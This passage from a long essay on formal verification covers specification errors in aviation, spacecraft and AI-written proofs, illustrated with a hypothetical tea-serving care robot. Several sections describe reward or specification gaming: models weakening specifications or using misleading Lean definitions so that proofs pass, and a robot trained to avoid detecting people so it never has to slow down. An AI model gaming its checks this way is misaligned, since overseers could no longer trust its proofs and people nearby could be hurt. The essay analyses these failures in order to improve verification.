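After a warning about changing winds, the crew came in fast and leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind. By then the wind had turned and was blowing mostly from behind, so the right wheels touched down well before the left ones. The wheels also took longer to spin up on the flooded runway.

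| Event | Distance from the start of the runway |
|---|---|
| Right wheels touch down | 770 m |
| Left wheels touch down, nine seconds later, and the system releases spoilers and reversers | 1,525 m |
| Wheel brakes begin to work, about four seconds after that | |
| End of the runway | 2,800 m |

The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the main cause and the design features that limited the use of the brakes as an additional one.

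The logic worked as designed and satisfied the safety property that the spoilers and reversers never open in flight. But its condition was sufficient for being on the ground, not necessary, so for those nine seconds the software classed the aircraft as flying while it rolled along the runway. Lowering the 6.3-tonne threshold would have opened the spoilers sooner at Warsaw, but a gust or a bounce during another landing could then have satisfied the condition in the air.

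The specification needed a second rule that forbids the opposite error, such as a limit on the time between first contact and full braking. A verifier would then have shown that no threshold satisfied both rules in every kind of weather, and the designers would have had to add a sensor or accept some risk. The robot's gripper also needs a second rule. If the only rule is "Never let go of the cup until it stands on the table", the robot will not release the cup to a resident who tries to take it.

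### Rules that pass for trivial reasons

Hardware engineers were among the first to use model checkers on a large scale, and they noticed that many of their rules passed trivially. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), of IBM's Haifa research laboratory, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* that typically 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

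In a chip where several units share a connection, the rule G (request → F grant) requires the chip to grant every request eventually. If a mistake in the model means that no unit ever sends a request, the rule is satisfied whether or not the chip can grant anything. The model checker then reports success, which gives the engineer no reason to look further.

The figure comes from one company and describes first runs, not finished chips. But the engineers were specialists working on components with a fixed list of inputs. If the tea robot's designers wrote 100 rules with similar care, about 20 would at first check nothing. For example, their world model might contain a resident who never falls, so every rule about falls would pass.

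Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make *every* rule pass. Suppose one engineer assumes that the kettle always delivers water above 60 °C, and another assumes that water in the cup never exceeds 55 °C. If the model also treats the two temperatures as equal at the moment of pouring, no trace that includes pouring can satisfy all the assumptions. With no such trace to check, the verifier accepts any claim about what happens after pouring, including both that the robot never scalds anyone and that it always does. Such a contradiction can be hard to see in a model with thousands of assumptions from different people.

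Readers can also misunderstand what a valid proof establishes. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Routine checks expose some of the tricks, such as adding a false axiom. But three of the files pass every automated proof check, including one by an independent program, because their proofs are valid and only their definitions are misleading. They can be caught only by reading the definitions. Sonny made these files to deceive, so they are little evidence of how often honest engineers make such mistakes. They matter more when AI systems write both the definitions and the proofs, since a system rewarded for accepted proofs could gain from a misleading definition.

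### Misunderstood requirements

Sometimes software meets its written requirements, but the requirements are wrong. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed to work, or because the programmers misunderstood how their software interacted with the rest of the system.

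Proving that the code satisfied those documents would not have removed errors of the first type. It would have shown that the spacecraft carried out the mistaken requirement in every possible run. But engineers found the errors Lutz studied by testing before or during the missions' preparation, so these errors also show that system tests can catch such mistakes when engineers can try out the whole machine.

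NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in December 1999 because of a fault that testing missed. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the ground so that the software could shut off the engines. The jolt of the legs unfolding, about 1,500 m above the surface, could trigger a false signal. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software probably stored a false signal from the unfolding. When it started to act on the sensors about 40 m above the surface, it would have shut off the engines at once, and the lander would have fallen. The review board could only call this the most probable cause because the lander sent no data during its descent.

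The A320's condition for touchdown was too strict, and the lander's was too lax. Both formulas for "on the ground" were only a line or two long, and whether they were adequate depended on how struts, wheels and legs behave in conditions that their writers had not described.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the cost of proofs limited verification to a few important programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem published machine-checked proofs about 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which took a few weeks and used the language model Claude to write the proofs.

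The specifications came from fuzz tests that already existed. Each test passes random data to one entry point of a library, such as the function that reads a file, and watches for trouble. The team turned the expected outcome into a property of the compiled program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives its content:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

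An assertion is a condition that programmers insert into the code and expect always to hold. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant whose kernel checked them. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

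Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs, so some of the proofs apply only to a fixed version of a library, and users of the old version get no guarantee.

The proofs are about a model of a computer, and each feature of the model limits them:

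| In the model | Outside the proof |
|---|---|
| A RISC-V processor | Programs compiled for the x86 and Arm chips in most computers |
| One thread of execution | Errors that arise when several threads run at once |
| A self-contained ("static") program | Programs that load shared libraries when they start |
| A description of how Linux behaves, and a fixed amount of memory | A Linux that behaves differently |
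| Hardware that follows its description | Faulty or abnormal hardware |
| The chosen entry points, with inputs under 64 MB | Every other way to use the library |

Engineers can reduce some of these limitations. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a whole Linux program for x86. The proof covers one program's execution from start to finish, so its scope is much smaller, but x86 is harder to model than RISC-V and far more common. Like the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, it concerns the compiled program, so nobody needs to trust the compiler.

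A better model of the processor would not help catch errors that the property doesn't cover. For example, a password-checking library could accept every password without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term *logic bugs* for errors in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. It explains that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to state those rules explicitly.

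The project did this in two cases where a suitable description of correct behaviour existed. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's compression code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. To test whether that description matched Python's actual behaviour, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so programs were all known edge cases. So even for a programming language, the evidence that the formal description matches what people use came from tests.

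In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would make proofs easy to produce. Ten months later, in *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, observed that the bottleneck had moved to specifications, models and assumptions. If AI removes most coding errors from verified software, failures like those of WPA2 and the A320 will make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

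### From verified software to open-ended tasks

A property like "no crash" suits many libraries because it hardly depends on what a library is for. The same method could show that the home robot's software, which is of the same kind, never crashes on any camera image of up to 64 MB. That would help, because a robot whose software fails while it holds a kettle is dangerous. But the robot could still pour the kettle into the resident's lap without crashing, and there is no existing test for "harmed nobody" to convert into a formula.

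Many of the failures occurred at the interface between two components, such as the handshake and the encryption, a verified protocol and its network code, or a landing leg and the software that read its sensor. An open-ended task creates more of these interfaces. A system with 10 components has 45 possible pairs, and one with 50 has 1,225. The developers of a distributed system at least know which network code they will ship, but an agent that installs a new tool during a task creates an interface that did not exist at the time of the proof.

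seL4's published assumptions are useful because there are few of them and they concern hardware and code that people can inspect. A similar list for an AI task in a home would include the habits of visitors, the stability of the furniture and the resident's health next year.

In some respects, the historical cases make verification look worse than it is. People report failures, not years without trouble, so these cases give no failure rate. Both the study by Fonseca and colleagues and the compiler tests found the verified parts unusually free of errors, and the 16 bugs the study found do not show that verified systems are less reliable than others. Verification left the remaining bugs in places where engineers could look for them.

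In other respects, the old cases make the problem look easier than it is for open-ended AI tasks. Wrong data, a decrypted packet and an aircraft beyond the end of the runway are all easy to recognise as failures, so engineers could trace them to their causes and correct the specification. A resident's gradual loss of the ability to look after herself is harder to notice, and she may never file a complaint. A controller trained to deliver as much tea as possible would also be more like an attacker than the A320's braking logic was, because exploiting a gap in its specification could increase the amount of tea it delivers. The closest historical parallel is therefore the attack on WPA2, where people deliberately searched for something the proofs had left out. They found the gap 12 years after the proof, even though the handshake has only four messages and its standard was public.

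## How can people find out whether a specification says what they meant?

No proof can show that a formula matches what people meant, because their intent was never written in mathematics. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Designers can still gather evidence of whether it is correct, using several methods that find different faults.

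Take the rule "whenever a person is detected, slow down". The tea robot's designers might write it as

G (person_detected → speed ≤ 0.3)

where "speed" is the speed of the wheels in metres per second. It looks like a faithful translation.

### Hazard analysis

Some faults lie in the idea behind a rule, so a team should look for them before it has a formula. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses people want to avoid, such as an injury, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as a fast robot close to a person. The team then draws a diagram of who controls what. The resident instructs the software, the software commands the wheels and the arm, and the sensors report back. For each command, the team asks how it could be unsafe, and then what could cause that. For the command "slow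 down", the answers might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Fault in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it when it should. | The resident is asleep under a blanket, and the detector misses her. | The rule depends on detection, not on where people are. |
| The software gives it when it does harm. | The robot is bringing heart medicine in an emergency. | The rule has no exceptions. |
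| The software gives it too early or too late. | The detector first reports her when the robot is 20 cm away. | The rule doesn't require the robot to detect people at any particular distance. |
| The software stops it too soon or continues it too long. | The detector loses her for one camera frame, and the robot speeds up. | The rule lapses with every missed frame. |

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) suggests a useful question for such workshops: "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?" The answers depend on who attends. A nurse, for example, is more likely than a programmer to think of the heart medicine.

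### Examples and vacuity checks

Once there is a formula, the team can try it on short runs that it has already labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Two are enough to expose further faults in the robot's rule:

- *Must pass:* the robot is moving at 1 m/s when it detects the resident 3 m away, and it brakes to 0.3 m/s within half a second. The formula rejects this run because the robot is still moving at 1 m/s at the moment of detection. The rule allows no time to brake.
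- *Must fail:* the robot detects the resident and rolls into her shins at 0.3 m/s. The formula accepts this run because it doesn't mention contact.

Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. He describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share, which required the result to have no repeats and contain only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found this flaw by testing the specification on wrong outputs.

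A vacuity check tests whether the rule ever applies. A model checker can search for a run in which person_detected is true while the robot is moving. Suppose it proves that there is none, because the controller points the camera at the floor whenever the robot drives. The robot then satisfies the rule without ever slowing down for anyone. An engineer's carelessness could have caused this, but so could training that rewards fast deliveries, since a robot that doesn't detect people never has to slow down for them. The flaw is that the robot can avoid the duty to slow down by keeping person_detected false. The IBM engineers who checked their formulas for vacuity were not dealing with a system that could learn to do this.

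### Mutation

A team can also introduce a fault on purpose and check whether the system then breaks the rule. If engineers change the controller so that the arm swings a kettle at 2 m/s near the resident while the wheels stand still, the system still satisfies the rule, because the rule covers only the wheels.

Engineers can also mutate the rule. They might replace person_detected with "true", which requires the robot to stay at or below 0.3 m/s all the time. If the controller still passes, the robot is always that slow, so the proof doesn't show how it responds to people. The specification then probably lacks a deadline for delivering the tea.

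There is good evidence that mutation finds faults that careful readers miss. For the benchmark *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,006 programming-contest problems with formal specifications, which human experts reviewed. They then generated wrong outputs, mostly by running damaged versions of the correct programs, and found 60 specifications that accepted some of these outputs. One was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for each if the number is absent. The specification also accepted the positions −9 and −8.

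### Counterexamples shown to people

After these checks, the designers might rewrite the rule as

G (G[0,0.5] near → F[0.5,0.5] slow)

Here "near" means that a person is actually within 2 metres of the robot, and "slow" means that no part of the robot moves faster than 0.3 m/s. Whenever someone has been near for half a second, the robot must be slow. This version allows time to brake, covers the arm and doesn't depend on the camera. Delivery times and contact need separate rules.

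A verifier tests a sensible controller against the new rule and reports a violation. The robot is driving down an empty corridor at 1 m/s, and a neighbour is sitting a metre away on the other side of the wall. Anyone who watches an animation of this run can see, without reading the formula, that the robot did nothing wrong and that "near" needs a better definition.

The designers may disagree about another counterexample, in which the resident has fallen and the robot breaks the rule by hurrying to her with a telephone. One designer wants an exception, while another fears that the robot will run over her hand. The counterexample shows that the team had never settled this question, so there was no shared intention for the formula to match.

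Since people can look at only a few runs, it helps to choose runs for which plausible readings of the specification give different results. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that does this for programs. It generates several candidate programs from a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the questions took little effort to answer.

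### How AI drafts specifications

Language models can now draft formulas. A typical system gives the model the requirement in English, the available predicates and perhaps some examples. The model writes a specification, a parser returns any grammar or type errors, and the model revises. Lahiri calls the translation of informal intent into checkable rules *intent formalization*. He also counts simple tests as specifications, so a team can start with a few tests and write full logical rules only where the risk justifies the work.

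He thinks the need is growing because AI writes code faster than people can review it. Even a short request can be ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of the 2 or deleting both. A programmer would ask which was meant, but a model may just pick one. Still, model-written rules can already be useful. In one test on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, they caught one in eight.

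How often models get a whole specification right depends heavily on how researchers test them. In VeriContest, models write specifications of contest programs in Rust. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 164 simpler problems and a method called COINS, which tries to prove that a specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short problems in the proof language Lean.

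| Test | Best model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, one attempt | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% |
| COINS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 28.0% |
| CLEVER, provably equivalent to the human reference | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, up to three runs | 41.6% |
| CLEVER, a valid reading of the English | The same | 98.8% |

The COINS score is probably too low, because a proof can fail when the prover is weak as well as when the specification is wrong. The best prover could confirm only 30.5 per cent of the specifications that human experts wrote for the same problems. Most of the weaker models' failures were syntax errors, which an agent with access to a parser can often fix.

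The two CLEVER figures differ mainly because many of the human-written reference specifications were wrong. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's authors accepted every one of these findings. In 15 problems, the reference specification used "P and Q" where it needed "if P then Q". For the robot, that mistake would give G (person_detected ∧ slow), which requires the robot to detect a person at every moment. In 13 other problems, the English allowed more than one sensible reading, and the agents chose a different one from CLEVER's authors. The 98.8 per cent figure also has a weakness, because the agents judged the validity of their own specifications, though the researchers inspected those judgements.

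Proofs have become cheap. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 proved only 13.8 per cent of VeriContest's programs correct on its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all of them correct, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. *Eureka* (2026) reports that four agent systems each prove at least 84.7 per cent of VERINA, a benchmark of 189 problems in Lean. Both scores measure only whether programs were proved to meet their specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues started from finished specifications and translated them into their own system. The benchmark's tests could validate only 658 of the 1,007 translations, so an AI agent reviewed the rest, though for many of them it checked only a sample.

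All of these problems require a function with a definite right answer, so they are much easier to specify than an errand. Zhan and colleagues' household rules are closer to the tea robot's, and the models in their test mistranslated many of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of agents that plan. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a formal planning language kept the meaning of the English. Dantas and colleagues gave most of the field's main findings the lowest grade for certainty, so newer studies may well produce very different figures.

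### When one model writes both the rule and the proof

A model that has to produce a specification, a program and a proof can succeed by making the specification easier to satisfy. *SpecRL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write specifications, reports that an empty rule such as "ensures true" can score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. The method therefore gives empty rules no reward. A rule that is too weak but not empty is harder to recognise.

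The model may also copy a mistake from the program into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 incorrect C programs, each with an English requirement, without telling them that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't meet the requirement.

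| Specifications by GPT-5.5 for 903 faulty programs | Number |
|---|---|
| Faithful, so the faulty program failed | 235 |
| Failed the program but misstated the requirement | 156 |
| Passed the program because the rule copied its error | 27 |
| Passed the program because the rule was too weak | 6 |
| Impossible to classify | 303 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 176 |

Only 33 faulty programs passed, but in most of those cases the model had described what the program did instead of what it should do. GPT-5.5 wrote specifications that counted as faithful for about a quarter of the programs, and the other two models did no better. Its true share may be higher, because the tests could not classify many of its specifications. The researchers also switched off the models' thinking mode, which probably lowered the scores.

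Their results for 500 *correct* programs show why a high pass rate can mislead. The three models' specifications passed verification most often, in 22.7 per cent of attempts, when the models were given only the code. The rate was 18.5 per cent when they were also given the requirement, and 9.3 per cent when they were given the requirement and only the first line of the code. A developer who tried to maximise passes would therefore withhold the requirement from the model, and the resulting proofs would show only that each program behaves as its code is written.

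Proof attempts catch only some bad specifications. In the CLEVER audit, they exposed only about half of the flawed references. The three agents wrote programs that provably satisfied 34, 33 and 24 of the other flawed references. If a model interprets "slow down" as applying only to the wheels, it can write a rule about the wheels, a controller that slows them, and a valid proof that the controller follows the rule, but the arm can still swing the kettle.

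### Independent drafts and back-translation

One way to check a rule is to have different models draft it separately. If one draft limits the speed of the wheels and the other limits the speed of every moving part, a solver can find a run that satisfies only the first, such as a parked robot swinging its arm too fast. A person then decides which draft matches the intended rule. OpenShell's solver does the same kind of search when it compares two permission policies.

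Different models seem to find many of the same faults. Sosso and colleagues' final list, based on Claude's runs, contained 81 problems with a flawed reference or helper definition. GPT-5.4 independently attributed the fault to the reference in 76 of them, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 62. But agreement between drafts is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that learned from similar text may produce the same misreading. Extra drafts also don't always include the right reading. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every sensible reading of the problems on which its draft had not matched the reference. The reference was sound in 24 of those problems, and Claude produced a matching reading for only nine of the 24.

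Another remedy is to translate the formula back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model is given the formula but not the requirement, and describes what the formula guarantees. A second model then compares that description with the requirement. For the robot's first rule, the description might be "Whenever the detector reports a person, the wheels turn slowly. Nothing else is required." A resident who reads this can ask about the blanket and the kettle.

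The first model must not see the requirement, because it would tend to repeat it. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points. They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. Averaged over faithful and faulty pairs, the method was right in 88 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for a single model that saw both texts. Much of that gain came from better instructions. In a version where the judge also saw the formula, the translation added almost nothing to the strongest judge's accuracy.

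In its main form, the method caught 88 per cent of the faulty statements in Lean and 94.5 per cent in Dafny, and it wrongly flagged between 8 and 22 per cent of the faithful ones, depending on the language. Suppose a team has 100 rules, of which 20 are faulty, and the method catches 90 per cent of the faulty rules and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the rest. People then have to examine 30 rules (18 faulty and 12 faithful) instead of all 100, and two faulty rules get through. However, the researchers and earlier benchmark builders made most of the faults artificially, for example by changing a number or negating a statement, and real misunderstandings may be harder to spot.

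### How well people read formal rules

A human audit is often the last step, but people are not very good at reading temporal logic. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether systems constrained by temporal logic rules would be safe and reach their goals. It concludes that such rules are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, found that researchers made errors similar to those of learners.

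The errors can be as small as one missing letter. Without the G, the formula person_detected → slow applies only to the first instant of the run, so the robot could speed past everyone it meets later without violating it. A reader who already knows what the rule is for can easily read the formula as if the G were there.

An expert's approval of a formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right. It would be better to ask the expert to predict whether the rule accepts particular runs and compare the answers with the verifier's. People without training can judge the same runs when they are shown as animations. A program can work out which runs to show from the formula alone, so this doesn't depend on a language model's translation.

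### Whose intent counts

A formula can match what one person meant and still be unacceptable to another. So far the designers have had only one resident to ask, but her daughter may have bought the robot, her husband may have poor balance, and the neighbour downstairs may have already been flooded once. The manufacturer also wants few complaints.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme includes work on this problem. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann explains that as AI takes over the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. ARIA wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and tools that help people express their requirements when knowledge is partial or spread among several people. A separate strand covers how groups could deliberate about acceptable risk and how mathematical bargaining methods could combine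 their preferences. ARIA has not yet shown that any of these ideas works for a real specification.

To see what a bargaining method does, suppose the resident and her husband have to agree on the robot's top speed near people. Each scores the options by how much better they are than having no robot. The scores here are invented for illustration.

| Top speed | Resident's gain | Husband's gain | Sum | Product |
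|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.3 m/s | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.6 m/s | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Adding the gains favours 0.6 m/s, which leaves the husband with almost no gain. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the gains, which here is 0.3 m/s. An advantage of his method is that the resident can't change the outcome by doubling all her scores, since that doubles every product. But the outcome also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the robot would then run at its factory setting of 0.5 m/s, the husband would be bargaining from a worse position. Neither method gives weight to the neighbour or a visiting toddler unless somebody includes them.

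### Who sets the acceptable probability

A rule such as P≤0.000001 [ F≤600 injured ] contains a number that somebody has to choose. Aviation regulators have done this for decades. For large airliners, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. European guidance explains where the figure comes from:

1. Past experience showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
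2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, which is one per 10 million hours.
3. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

So the target was based on a risk the public already lived with, and the figure of 100 is arbitrary, according to the guidance. An engineer can at least list an airliner's critical failures and check whether 100 is about right, but no such count exists for a robot that runs errands.

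Nuclear regulators have instead compared the risk with other dangers in people's lives. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the reactor may add up to 5 in 10 million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, whose scheme grew out of a debate about nuclear power, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those thresholds, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

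At ten trips a day, the robot's limit of one injury in a million trips allows a yearly injury risk of about 1 in 270. If one injury in 100 were fatal, the yearly risk of death would be about 1 in 27,000, which falls between the British thresholds. The maker would then have to show that a safer robot would cost far more than the extra safety was worth.

Without a public standard, the limit may end up being whatever default an engineer chose. Almohammadi and colleagues designed a care agent that switches to a more cautious mode when a risk score reaches 0.6, or 0.4 where lives are at stake. They derived the score from psychological theories and default weights, and tested the thresholds in simulation. That is a reasonable way to study a design, but a family can't learn from it how often the agent will fail to call for help.

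The choice of comparison can matter more than any refinement of the formula. In the earlier example, the resident scalded herself on 30 of 100,000 afternoons when she made her own tea. If the robot must be no worse than she was, it may scald someone on 3 afternoons in 10,000. If it may add only 0.1 per cent to the existing risk, as in the American nuclear goal, the limit is 3 in 10 million. The resident might accept the first limit because she gets the tea, but a visitor who doesn't drink tea could reasonably ask for the second.

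## Can a specification ever cover every harm in an open world?

Even if the resident, her husband and the neighbour agreed on a limit for injuries, the robot might still cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought to count. Several researchers argue that no specification can prevent this. Their arguments come from information theory, law, the theory of computation and biology, and do not all lead to the same conclusion.

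An *exact* specification forbids every harmful action and permits every harmless one. A *cautious* specification also forbids every harmful action, but it forbids some harmless ones too, as when the robot treats everything missing from its floor plan as a person. A cautious specification is enough for safety, so an argument against exact specifications may not apply to cautious ones.

### Young's argument from information theory

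Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is mathematically impossible. The argument uses four quantities:

- *O* is the ground truth, a function that gives the correct verdict, harmful or not, for every possible state.
- *I* is the information that the specification contains.
- H(*O*) is the entropy of the ground truth, which measures in bits how uncertain the verdict on a random state is. It is 1 if half of all states are harmful, and 0 if none are.
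- I(*O*; *I*) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which the specification reduces that uncertainty.

Young's theorem states that if the ground truth is external to the specification, then

I(*O*; *I*) < H(*O*)

The proof is by contradiction. If the two quantities were equal, *I* would determine *O* completely. But *O* is external, so it contains information that *I* lacks.

The inequality adds little, because mutual information can never exceed entropy, and the two are equal exactly when the specification determines the truth. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that no specification can determine an external truth, which the proof assumes at the start. But a specification can determine some external truths. For example, the rules of chess exist outside every chess program, yet a program can contain all of them and correctly classify every move as legal or illegal. Harm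 may well be different, but that needs a separate argument.

Young offers an argument based on *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely people's interpretations of a word vary. Some people count only physical injury as harm, while others include distress or lost money. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee agreement with a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. In support, Young infers from positive entropy, H(*O*) > 0, that the specification must miss something, which doesn't follow. A coin toss, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit, but a written record of the result captures all of it.

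The conjecture does draw on a sound observation. If two people know all the facts and still disagree about whether the resident was harmed, no formula can match both judgments. But no doctor or judge could agree with both people either, so this weakness is not specific to formal languages.

Young also proposes the ratio I(*O*; *I*)/H(*O*) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger. An invented example shows why this measure fails for cautious rules. Suppose the robot hands over 100 cups, half of them with lids. The resident's hand shakes half the time, whether or not there is a lid, and she is scalded whenever her hand shakes and the lid is missing. Then 25 handovers are harmful, and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

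| Rule | Harmful handovers permitted | Harmless handovers forbidden | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over a cup without a lid. | 0 | 25 | 0.38 |
| Forbid 24 of the 25 harmful handovers and nothing else. | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |

The lid rule has the worse score, although it is the only one that prevents every scald. The ratio measures how well a rule predicts harm, and a strict rule predicts harm badly because it forbids so much that is harmless. Young's inequality can therefore hold for a rule that prevents all harm.

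Caution does not solve the whole problem, because somebody still has to know that a lidded cup never scalds anyone, and the rule does not address harms other than scalds. In an open world, designers can't be sure they have forbidden everything harmful. Young recommends building systems that can work safely with incomplete specifications, and suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

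### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long argued about how far the words of a rule can settle a case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that rules have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, and he later called this feature of language *open texture*.

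Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but the purpose of the rule against vehicles gives little reason to keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller wanted to show that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

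A formal rule must give a definite answer even in borderline cases. A monitor that evaluates vehicle(x) for a child's tricycle returns either true or false, because its programmers had to choose a boundary for the category. Open texture therefore doesn't prevent anyone from writing a formal rule, but the rule can give an answer that nobody wanted. For example, a robot that must never open the door to strangers at night keeps out burglars, but also the paramedics the resident has just called.

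*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what happens in every possible state of the world. Economists consider such contracts routinely impossible, because people cannot foresee every event, drafting is costly, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. For example, a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at a price of $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

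Parties to a contract may deliberately leave a question open because they expect that they or a court will know more later. They may also leave out performance incentives because they can measure only part of what they want. If a school can measure test scores but not creativity, paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect creativity, so a fixed salary can be better. A robot that optimizes an incomplete proxy may likewise neglect whatever the proxy omits.

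Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then consider a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same written terms would walk around the vase. She knows a court would make her pay for it or her employer would think badly of her, so her contract in effect contains an *implied term* that she avoid knocking over vases.

They conjecture that AI systems will also need a way to consult the norms around them. They consider writing those norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, the boxes may contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the patients may believe that breaking this particular vase would anger the gods.

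Legal rules can work despite being incomplete because a court can decide the hard cases afterwards. This works well for losses that money can replace, such as a broken vase, but less well for deaths, and it relies on a defendant who fears the penalty. In negligence cases, courts also consider what a person could have known in advance, not only the damage. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that people should likewise judge an AI system against a target they fixed beforehand. Otherwise, they could call any bad outcome a violation, and nobody could test whether a system had met its specification.

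Designers can move some of the judgement to before the event by making the robot ask:

G (do(x) → clearly_permitted(x) ∨ approved(x))

The symbol ∨ means "or". Under this rule, when the list of permitted actions has a gap, the robot asks a question instead of causing an accident. If it takes 1,000 actions a day and 1 per cent are unclear, the resident has to answer ten questions a day. At 10 per cent, she has to answer a hundred, and she will soon approve actions without reading the questions. The rule also fails when an unusual case looks like an ordinary one. For example, if the list permits opening the front door for the daughter's friend, the robot may let him in even on a day when he comes to steal.

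People can also revise the rules as they learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the weakness lies in closing and freezing a specification, not in writing one. But revision has its own risk, because an AI system's actions can change the values by which people judge it, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. For example, a resident who gets used to a camera in her bedroom may delete the rule against it.

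### What Rice's theorem rules out

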